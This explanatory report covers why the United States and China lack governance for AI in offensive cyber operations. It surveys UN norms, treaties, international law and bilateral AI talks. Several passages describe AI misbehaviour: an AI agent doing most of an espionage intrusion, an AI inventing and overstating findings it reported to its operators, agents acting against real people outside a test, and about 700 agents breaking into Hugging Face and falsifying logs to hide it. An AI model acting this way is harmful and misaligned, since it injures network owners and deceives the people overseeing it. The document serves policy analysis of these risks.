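# Why the United States and China have no credible governance for AI in cyber operations

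## AI in cyber operations and what governing it would require

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage a target's systems or data. It is offensive when it takes place inside networks the operator has no permission to enter. States have run offensive operations for decades with teams of human specialists. AI systems now do a growing part of that work. They search software for flaws, write code to exploit them and, in some recent cases, carry out most of the steps of an intrusion, from the first scan to the theft of files.

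The United States and China matter most in governing AI in cyber operations because their companies build the leading AI models and their governments are rivals in cyberspace. No agreement between them limits this use of AI, and neither has published rules for its own conduct that an outsider could check. What such rules could achieve depends on how a cyber operation works and which parts of it AI can now carry out.

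### The stages of an operation

An intrusion begins with reconnaissance, in which the operators find out which of the target's machines face the internet, what software those machines run and who works there. Then they look for a flaw, which may lie in the software, in the way someone configured it, or in an employee who will give away a password. The most prized kind is a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and for which no fix exists. Operators often manage without one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began through four routes. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* lists them as flaws in public-facing applications, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up access), misuse of valid accounts,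 and flaws in remote-access services.

Operators who break into a network usually gain control of one machine, which seldom holds what they came for. They then move through the network by collecting passwords and other credentials, trying them on more machines and gaining wider access rights, until they reach the systems they are after. The last stage is to steal something or cause some effect.

Cyber operations take skilled labour, which has long limited what states can do. Sophisticated attacks need months of planning and thousands of hours of work, according to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. An army that wants to disable a power grid on a given day has to start work long before. CNAS offers these demands as a reason why cyber attacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although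 many experts had predicted a sweeping digital offensive.

The last stage also determines what kind of operation it is. Espionage copies information and leaves the systems running. A cyber attack, in the strict sense, disrupts, alters or destroys systems or information. Pre-positioning means gaining access to a rival's systems in peacetime and keeping it, so that the operator can disrupt them later. The earlier stages look much the same in all three. If engineers at a power company find an intruder who has copied network diagrams and created an administrator account, the intruder could be a spy collecting industrial information or an armed force preparing to cut the power in a war. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict collected by other scholars, one of which calls attack a "lesser included case" of espionage. A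 rule that forbade attack but not espionage would therefore permit nearly all the preparation an attack requires.

### From assistant to agent

AI can enter this sequence as an assistant. An operator asks a model to explain a piece of software or draft some code, reads the answer, and decides what to do next. This speeds up the work, but the operator's time still limits the pace. With an AI agent, a program gives the model a goal and a set of tools, such as a network scanner and a command line. The model chooses a step, a tool carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the loop repeats with little human direction, so one person can supervise many intrusions at once.

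In September 2025 CNAS still described AI mainly as a tool for single tasks and treated the automation of a whole operation as a future development. In the middle of that month Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a campaign that came fairly close to it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published two months later, describes how a group connected Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to ordinary open-source tools for security testing. Anthropic labels the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology corporations, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

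The division of labour, on Anthropic's account, ran as follows:

| Stage | What the AI did | What the human operators decided |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and catalogued hundreds of services | Which organisations to target |
| Finding a flaw | Identified weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Nothing until the AI reported its findings |
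| Entry | Delivered the exploit and surveyed the network behind it | Whether to go ahead with exploitation |
| Movement | Collected credentials and worked out which systems each one opened | Whether to use the credentials, above all on sensitive systems |
| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and what to keep |

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human work took two to ten minutes. Stealing a database took the agent two to six hours and its supervisor at most twenty minutes. Anthropic also saw signs that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Such a handoff can let an intrusion that starts as espionage serve another purpose.

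The percentage is an uncertain estimate that Anthropic inferred from the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak, requests arrived at several per second, faster than any person could type them, so the claim of heavy automation is hard to dismiss. But Anthropic can see only what happens inside its own product. The operators may have done other work by hand or with other software, so the real human share may have been larger. The company published no logs or sample prompts, so outsiders have to take both the estimate and the attribution to China largely on trust.

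There are stronger doubts about how well the AI worked. Anthropic itself reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming credentials that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Some outside researchers cited these failures to question how effective the campaign had been, and some pointed to the poor quality of malware written by AI, as Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* recounts. Other experts complained that Anthropic had shared too few details for defenders to act on. The campaign breached only a handful of some 30 targets, but a group would accept roughly that success rate if each attempt took a few minutes of its attention.

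Governments have reported more such activity since. On 19 November 2026 the European Commission confirmed that "an AI generated cyber campaign" had forced it to shut down several applications temporarily. Investigators reportedly found that the attackers had used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which a language model runs an intrusion largely by itself. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) says Microsoft then reported that hackers linked to China and North Korea had the same framework. Canada disclosed on 30 November that intruders using "AI-enabled tools" had been active in its government networks for several weeks. Officials added that many of the techniques and flaws were already familiar, and that AI mainly helped attackers find and use them sooner. Much less is publicly known about these cases than about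 GTG-1002, where the company that supplied the model could observe the campaign directly.

### What current models can do

The most detailed public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models exceeded both trends. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released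 only to selected organisations.

Nobody can say with much confidence how far those two models exceeded the trend. AISI's collection has only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them. AISI timed people on little more than a third of its tasks, so the human time for most tasks is an expert's guess. AISI also caps the amount of text a model may process per task, which lowers scores. Without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

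AISI therefore relies increasingly on cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to complete many steps in sequence. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range called "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and a harder one, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. Both were small networks without defenders, and the model began with a foothold in each.

The hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger protections than earlier ranges, and AISI planted no route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models were given the goal of gaining administrative control of the research division's Windows systems, with no further guidance.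 They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for the same model but does not say whether that is a median. Both figures are far below the thousands of hours that CNAS counts for a sophisticated human operation, though the two kinds of work are not equivalent.

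The test's largest gap is that nobody actively defended the network. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but no security team or defensive AI watched for alarms, cut off infected computers or changed passwords. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials, because the feature worked poorly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models skip a step that the designers had intended. The network had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the NCSC, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more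 secure than many live ones. Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. AISI calls its findings a floor, since a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve on them.

OpenAI had reached a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra three months earlier. The company sorts its models by the severity of harm they could enable, and *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, declared that Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a broad goal. In one test, Astra found two zero-days unknown to the test's designers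 and used them in its solution. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

An outside evaluation by the security firm Irregular was more reserved. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings can both be true, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and the firms tested Astra against different systems. Irregular's scores for separate skills are more informative. Astra scored 100 percent in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 percent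 in avoiding detection, compared with 51. On this evidence, the newest models have become much better at breaking in but hardly any better at staying hidden. A test range without defenders cannot measure the ability to stay hidden, which is most of what a state needs to keep access to a rival's power grid for years.

Testing at this level is itself hazardous. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in 2026 after agents acted against real people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the controls it added before resuming most of the work.

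### What a credible mechanism would need

Officials and companies use the word "governance" for anything from a statement of principles to a treaty. A credible mechanism needs a defined rule and someone with the authority to apply it. It also needs a way to detect breaches and consequences for whoever commits them, because compliance would otherwise be voluntary.

Anthropic's response to GTG-1002 had all four parts on a small scale. The company forbids the use of its models for intrusions, it can close accounts, it found the campaign in its logs, and the group lost its access. Both this response and OpenAI's classification govern through access to the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level even during development, and an internal group of company leaders advises on whether they suffice. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and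 release while it strengthened the safeguards. But the company writes the rule, runs the tests and bears the cost of its decision, so outsiders have little assurance that it would decide the same way under heavier commercial pressure.

Controlling access also has limits that no company can remove. Just Security points out that Anthropic could discover and stop GTG-1002 only because the hackers were using a proprietary model on the company's own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own hardware, where its maker can't monitor its use or cut off access. Help Net Security reports that Haigh, citing AISI, puts such models four to six months behind the frontier and expects open models to have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. A government with its own models, or with a willing domestic supplier, also doesn't need access from a foreign company.

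A state could also regulate its own use of AI in cyber operations, and the right-hand column of the table above shows where such a rule could apply. It might require a named official to approve every move from reconnaissance to exploitation, keep logs for an inspector to examine, and penalize officers who skip the approval. The timings in GTG-1002 suggest that this approval could easily become a formality. A supervisor who spends ten minutes reviewing four hours of an agent's work is relying on the agent's summary, and Claude's summaries contained fabrications. Even a strict rule would reassure only the people allowed to see the logs. Because agencies keep their operations secret, a rival government would have no way to tell whether the rule was strict.

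Rules between states would have to be credible to that rival, and each of the four parts is harder to supply between states. No authority stands above the two governments to apply a rule, so the injured side has to impose any penalty for a breach itself, through sanctions, exposure or retaliation. Detection depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an operation and which state, if any, is responsible. Enforcing a rule about AI would also require evidence that AI was used. The victim of an intrusion finds commands and stolen credentials in its records, but these may not show whether a person or an agent issued the commands, which Anthropic could tell only because it was running the model.

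## International rules that already touch AI and cyber operations

Governments have discussed cyber operations at the United Nations since 1998, when the General Assembly received its first draft resolution on the subject, according to *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Separate talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and other forums have since taken up military AI in general. Older international law also binds states, whatever tools they use.

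No one wrote these rules for AI agents that break into networks, but some apply anyway. They restrain the United States and China only to the extent that they provide the rule, authority, detection and penalty that a credible mechanism needs.

### The eleven norms of 2015

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States and China, agreed on eleven norms for state conduct in cyberspace. These norms are shared expectations with no legal force of their own. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them, and UN members have reaffirmed them by consensus several times, including in the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), the final report of a working group open to every member.

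The best-known norm protects critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. An American delegate restated it in July 2026, saying that states "should not conduct or knowingly support malicious cyber activity targeting critical infrastructure", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The norm itself is narrower than his statement. It covers activity that both violates a state's obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. An intruder who gains administrator access at a power company and then waits has not damaged or interrupted anything, so a government could pre-position itself in a rival's grid and still claim to respect the norm. The norm doesn't cover spying on the company either.

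AI has made two other norms more important. Under these norms, states should encourage people to report software flaws they find, and should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools. Neither norm forbids an intelligence agency from keeping secret the zero-days its models discover. Governments haven't settled whether an open-weight model with strong cyber skills counts as a malicious tool, since it can help defenders just as well.

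The norms do not mention AI, but a state that blacks out a city with an AI agent breaks the same norm as one that does it with a team of specialists. The bigger weakness is that no body has the authority to decide whether a state has broken a norm, so each government judges for itself.

At the July session, the American delegate accused unnamed members of planning operations against other members' infrastructure and promised that the United States would make them "pay a heavy price". Iran's delegate accused the United States and Israel of more than 100 cyberattacks a day during the fighting of February 2026. Russia's delegate, responding to accusations from several European countries, objected that nobody had produced evidence or contacted Moscow through the UN's directory of contact points, which exists for such cases. All these governments belong to the consensus behind the norms, but the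 UN has no procedure for checking whether their accusations are true.

### The permanent forum and its limits

The working group ended in July 2025. Its report warns that language models make it easier to carry out malicious operations, for example by writing malware. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the report also calls for the safety and security of AI systems and their training data. Neither statement limits a government's use of AI agents to attack.

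*AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the European Union and several developing countries proposed prioritizing emerging AI threats. The United States and Israel opposed addressing these threats in any detail, which they considered outside the mandate of both the working group and its successor.

That successor is the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum that the General Assembly established through resolution 80/16. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* lists the five parts of its mandate: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for states with weak defences. All members meet once a year, and a conference reviews the forum every five years. Decisions require consensus, so the United States and China can each block any rule.

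The first full session on substance took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Many delegates raised AI, and a few specifically addressed autonomy. The Netherlands warned that the growing use of agentic AI was accelerating the threat, and Greece expressed concern about "autonomous cyber tools" and the latest frontier models. Pakistan went further than most and called for regulatory guardrails on offensive cyber capabilities, according to the United Nations transcript of an afternoon meeting. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had a position paper ready that week. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) rejects sabotage of critical infrastructure and calls for cyber rules that keep pace with technology.

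The session produced no such rules. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements. The American delegate replied that a binding agreement was "impossible" while some members were attacking others, and that the forum would succeed by building on the existing consensus. His objection has some force, because a treaty does little against a party that already ignores its promises, but it also applies to the voluntary norms he wanted every state to follow.

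Much of the detailed work now falls to two smaller groups. One, led by Australia and Egypt, covers emerging threats and the effect of new technology on critical infrastructure, so it is the natural place to discuss AI agents. The other focuses on helping states build their defences. Their first meetings are scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to Global Partners Digital (2026).

These groups will have fewer outside experts because states blocked many of the applicants. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 50 of the 92 non-governmental organisations that applied to take part were blocked. One objection is enough to exclude an applicant, and Russia alone objected to 43. This is a serious loss on AI because private companies hold much of the evidence. Governments learned how GTG-1002 worked only because Anthropic published what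 it had seen.

### Criminals and commercial hacking tools

Unlike the norms, the UN Convention against Cybercrime is a treaty and would bind the states that join it. They would have to criminalise acts such as illegal access to computers and help one another collect electronic evidence. States began signing it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. A year later it had 95 signatories, but only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam had ratified it. It needs forty ratifications to enter into force. China has signed, and the United States has declined to.

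Anjum and Abdalla (2026) point out in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that the convention does not depend on a particular technology. A criminal who uses an AI agent to break into a bank's computers commits illegal access, just as one who types the commands does. China and Russia have nonetheless proposed additional offences involving AI. China's proposal covers the deliberate spread of false information with AI and Russia's covers the criminal use of AI more broadly, but neither addresses what a government's own hackers may do.

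The convention is limited here mainly because it deals with crime. It helps police in one state investigate with police in another, which assumes that both governments want the suspect caught. A government that ordered an intrusion has no reason to hand over the people who carried it out.

The Pall Mall Process deals with companies that sell spyware and other hacking tools. Britain and France launched it in 2024, and a voluntary code of practice for governments followed in 2025. The code encourages states to control the export of such tools and to buy and use them responsibly. The United States signed the founding declaration, but China did not join. Because the process focuses on commercial tools, it would be relevant to an AI agent sold for breaking into phones, but not to one that an agency builds for itself.

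### The military AI track

In February 2023 the United States introduced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. The declaration covers military AI in general and sets no separate rule for cyber operations, though several of its commitments would suit an offensive cyber agent. It calls for senior officials to oversee uses with serious consequences, for armed forces to test their systems, and for operators to be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is voluntary and provides for no inspection. It also concerns armed forces, whereas civilian intelligence services carry out much of the world's cyber espionage.

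The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same month. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported its general call for responsible use. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action" and China declined. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. Both governments stopped endorsing the texts as they became more specific. The REAIM documents are broad enough to cover military cyber operations but contain no instructions specific to them.

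The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution affirms that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views. It is not binding and sets no limit on cyber operations.

The most precise text comes from the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that both the United States and China have joined. In March 2026 the chair circulated a draft describing such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. Read broadly, this description could include an agent that finds a control system and destroys it, but only if software counts as a weapon. The talks also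 concern lethal systems, while most cyber operations kill nobody, and espionage and pre-positioning are not meant to.

Even within that narrower field, negotiators had not agreed on any rules in March. Observers counted more than 70 states in favour of starting negotiations based on the draft. The United States and Russia opposed a new binding instrument. The American delegation also objected to the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead.

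### How the two tracks leave a gap

The table sets the arrangements side by side. None of them includes inspectors or any other independent means of detecting a breach.

| Arrangement | What it covers | AI or cyber operations? | United States and China | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN norms of 2015 | State conduct in cyberspace | Cyber operations, without mention of AI | Both accept them | The victim may accuse, sanction or retaliate |
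| Global Mechanism | Talks on cyber threats, norms and law | Cyber operations; delegates discuss AI as a threat | Both belong to it | It has no rules of its own to break |
| Convention against Cybercrime | Crimes by individuals and the sharing of evidence | Cybercrime by any technical means | China has signed, the United States has not | Nothing yet, as it is not in force |
| Pall Mall Process | Trade in hacking tools and their use | Cyber intrusion, with no separate regime for AI agents | The United States signed the 2024 declaration, China did not | No set penalty |
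| Political Declaration | Military AI | AI, with no separate rule for cyber operations | The United States wrote it, China has not endorsed it | No set penalty |
| REAIM summits | Military AI | AI, with no separate rule for cyber operations | Both supported the 2023 text, only the United States the 2024 text, neither the 2026 text | No set penalty |
| General Assembly resolution of 2024 | Military AI | AI, with no separate rule for cyber operations | Neither voted against it | No set penalty |
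| Autonomous weapons talks | Weapons that select and engage targets | Autonomy in weapons, with no separate rule for cyber operations | Both take part; the United States opposed a new binding instrument in March 2026 | No rules agreed as of March 2026 |

In the cyber track, governments have openly left AI to other UN processes. New Zealand's delegate told the July session that various processes were already dealing with AI and its governance. He wanted the Global Mechanism to avoid duplicating them and focus on building a shared understanding of what AI means for cybersecurity. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary prepared with the help of AI tools, lists the wish to avoid such duplication among the main points of the debate on threats.

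No forum has a clear mandate to negotiate limits on AI agents in offensive cyber operations. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it confined both to non-military uses. The forums on military AI could cover cyber operations, but so far they have produced only general principles or drafts about weapons, and these texts do not address the subject.

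A new mandate may not be necessary. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* argues that the existing norms can deal with AI because they address behaviour and intent rather than technology. This is convincing for an attack that a government plans and orders, but less so when an AI agent does something nobody planned, as the legal rules show.

### What existing law already forbids

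International law applies in cyberspace, as UN members have repeatedly agreed, but they disagree about how it applies. The most detailed guide is the Tallinn Manual, whose second edition appeared in 2017. Legal experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. It has no official status, but governments and scholars often use it as a starting point, even when they disagree with it.

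Sovereignty is a state's right to control what happens on its territory. The Tallinn experts concluded that a cyber operation violates it if the operation causes physical damage in another country or disables equipment so that it needs repair or replacement. They could not agree about milder effects. Britain's government disagreed in 2018, saying it saw no specific rule against cyber operations beyond the general ban on intervening in other states' affairs. Espionage is even harder to challenge. The Tallinn experts found that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the way a state carries it out may be. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi tried to add a limit that the law lacks by pledging that their countries would not steal trade secrets.

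The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force. Most governments treat a cyber operation as a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional use of force. Opening a dam's gates and drowning people downstream would qualify, but copying the dam's engineering plans would not, whether a person or an AI system did it. A state may defend itself by force only against an armed attack, which usually means the most serious uses of force.

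The law of state responsibility allows a state injured by a lesser wrong to take countermeasures, which are proportionate steps that would otherwise be unlawful, to make the wrongdoer stop. It may take them only against the responsible state, and if it misjudges attribution, it commits a wrong of its own. Countermeasures come closest to a legal penalty for breaking the rules, but the victim has to establish the facts, assess the law and risk retaliation. The UN Security Council could in principle impose a penalty instead, but the United States and China can each veto it.

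During a war, the law of armed conflict adds duties. Forces must direct attacks at military targets, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take precautions to reduce that harm. The law's application to cyberspace is politically contested. In the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), Cuba argues against forcing the idea that it applies there, because doing so would tacitly accept armed conflict in cyberspace. In the same collection, Australia regrets that the working group's report left out much of what states had come to agree on in this area. Egypt calls it "very alarming" that the Global Mechanism has no dedicated group on international law, so states have to find time for the hardest legal questions in the annual session.

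### Where an autonomous agent strains the law

Suppose a military unit instructs an AI agent to copy files from a foreign port authority. To get past an obstacle, the agent changes a server's settings, which shuts down the port's cranes. The operation began as espionage, which international law barely restricts, but it ended up disabling equipment without any officer choosing that result. With reviews as brief as those in GTG-1002, a supervisor could easily miss the change.

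The norm on critical infrastructure covers only intentional damage, so the government could describe the stopped cranes as an accident. A victim would have trouble disproving this, because the evidence would be in the attacker's instructions and logs. Legal responsibility does not always require intent. A state can violate another's sovereignty without meaning to, and it is responsible for what its officials do even when they exceed their orders. On the most natural reading, an agent is a tool of those officials, so the state is responsible for its errors too. The hard cases are rules that do depend on a person's state of mind, above all those on war crimes. If a commander sends out an agent without knowing what it will attack, a prosecutor may be unable to show that anyone intended to hit a hospital.

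State control is harder to establish when the operator is not an official. Delegates from the Netherlands and France described the line between state and non-state hackers as increasingly blurred. A state is responsible for what a private group does on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" over the particular operations in question. That standard is hard to meet even when people do all the work. A government could pay a contractor and provide a list of industries of interest, and the contractor could pass the list to an AI agent that selects the companies itself. Both the government and the contractor could then deny that they directed any particular intrusion.

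The law of armed conflict assumes that before an attack, an officer judges roughly what the target is, which civilians depend on it and how far the damage could spread. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, told the July session that AI would increase the speed and scale of cyber operations. It fears indiscriminate attacks, damage to civilian infrastructure and uncontrolled escalation, especially where networks are closely connected. Claude invented some of its findings during GTG-1002, so an officer who relies on an agent's description of a network may approve an attack in good faith based on false information. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them, so the question is whether it was reasonable to trust the agent at all.

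Due diligence is the duty of a state not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another country. The International Court of Justice recognised it in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Whether it binds states in cyberspace is still disputed. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, an opinion piece, argues that it is a binding rule that governments have never applied. In July, Malawi's delegate called it a voluntary norm, and it is one of the UN's eleven voluntary norms.

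AI makes the dispute matter more because a model may run in a country that has nothing to do with the operation. The group behind GTG-1002 used the service of an American company, Anthropic. If that service ran on servers in the United States, a victim elsewhere could argue that the American government had a duty to stop the campaign once it knew. It is unclear whether Anthropic's knowledge would count as the government's, or how closely a state must watch the models on its territory. The duty is even harder to apply to open-weight models, because the developer's country may never learn that an operation is under way.

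## The United States–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China could agree on rules to restrain their own agencies without a UN forum, and they have discussed AI directly since 2023. By early December 2026 these talks had produced four results, none of which limits cyber operations: a statement on nuclear weapons, an agreement to hold a dialogue, an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, and an understanding about military AI that is known mainly from one American official's account.

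### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The talks go back to a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, and they authorised talks that began in Switzerland in 2024.

A large American delegation arrived in Geneva with high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic. The Chinese side quickly turned to American export controls on advanced technology such as AI chips. Beijing sees these controls as an attempt to hold China back.

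Two officials from the Biden administration explain this reaction differently. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, says Chinese leaders suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. He also thinks they found the most extreme risks abstract, because China was focused more on using AI throughout its economy than on building the most powerful model. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Beijing was so unconcerned. He says China did not fall behind deliberately, and its leading laboratories complain of too little computing power.

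The disagreement matters because a frightening new model might persuade a government that had thought the danger remote, but would do little to reassure one that suspected a trap. The Chinese complaint also had some merit, since Washington was asking for cooperation on safety while withholding chips from China.

In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this more broadly, as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, gives the narrower version, that people must decide whether to use the weapons. Under that version, an AI system could still analyse radar data for the officer who decides.

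Neither version covers cyber operations. An AI agent that broke into a nuclear command network could cause a crisis without deciding to launch anything. The promise was also easy to make, because neither government had much reason to want a machine to make the decision to launch. Sullivan still valued it as proof that the two sides could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found little interest.

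### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Interest in the talks returned in the spring of 2026 because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which people in industry and government saw as a cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May.

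This was a more concrete danger than the one the Americans had raised in Geneva. People could worry about a model that finds flaws in a bank's software without believing in runaway AI. But it didn't remove the suspicion. Remler says many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and some leaders of Chinese laboratories have said they may never catch up with their American competitors. A government in that position could want a warning line and still resist any limit that would preserve the American lead.

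Washington also had doubts. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race with a single winner. American officials had also come to believe that earlier agreements with Beijing, including the Obama administration's on cybersecurity, had disadvantaged American companies. The White House therefore set a modest goal for the summit. A senior official said beforehand that the two sides should open a conversation about a channel and that its form was "yet to be determined".

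The summit did not settle that form. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), dated 17 May, announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and a visit by Xi to Washington in the autumn. The summit also created consultative bodies, including boards for trade and investment. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. The two governments did not agree on an incident channel until four months later.

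### The two texts of September

Economic officials prepared the September agreement. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two sides had discussed AI during consultations on trade. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official on relations with China, used those meetings to press for the channel. His counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng.

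Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the American account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last night of the visit. Xinhua published the Chinese account, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on 26 September. Each has only a few sentences on AI.

| | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
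|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Both agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

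The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he says makes the intelligence sound fake. Since September, his administration has used "super intelligence" as its official term for AI in general. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to adopt it. But China's text keeps "artificial intelligence", and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

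Neither text defines an incident, which is a bigger difficulty than the different names they use. The names probably matter little in practice. Most other writing uses "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, so a government that wanted to keep quiet about a failure could argue that an ordinary AI agent had not caused an "SI incident", but that would be a strained reading of the American usage.

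The September texts do not indicate whether Washington should have told Beijing about two incidents in 2026. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Both incidents were serious and involved an American company's models, but neither victim was Chinese.

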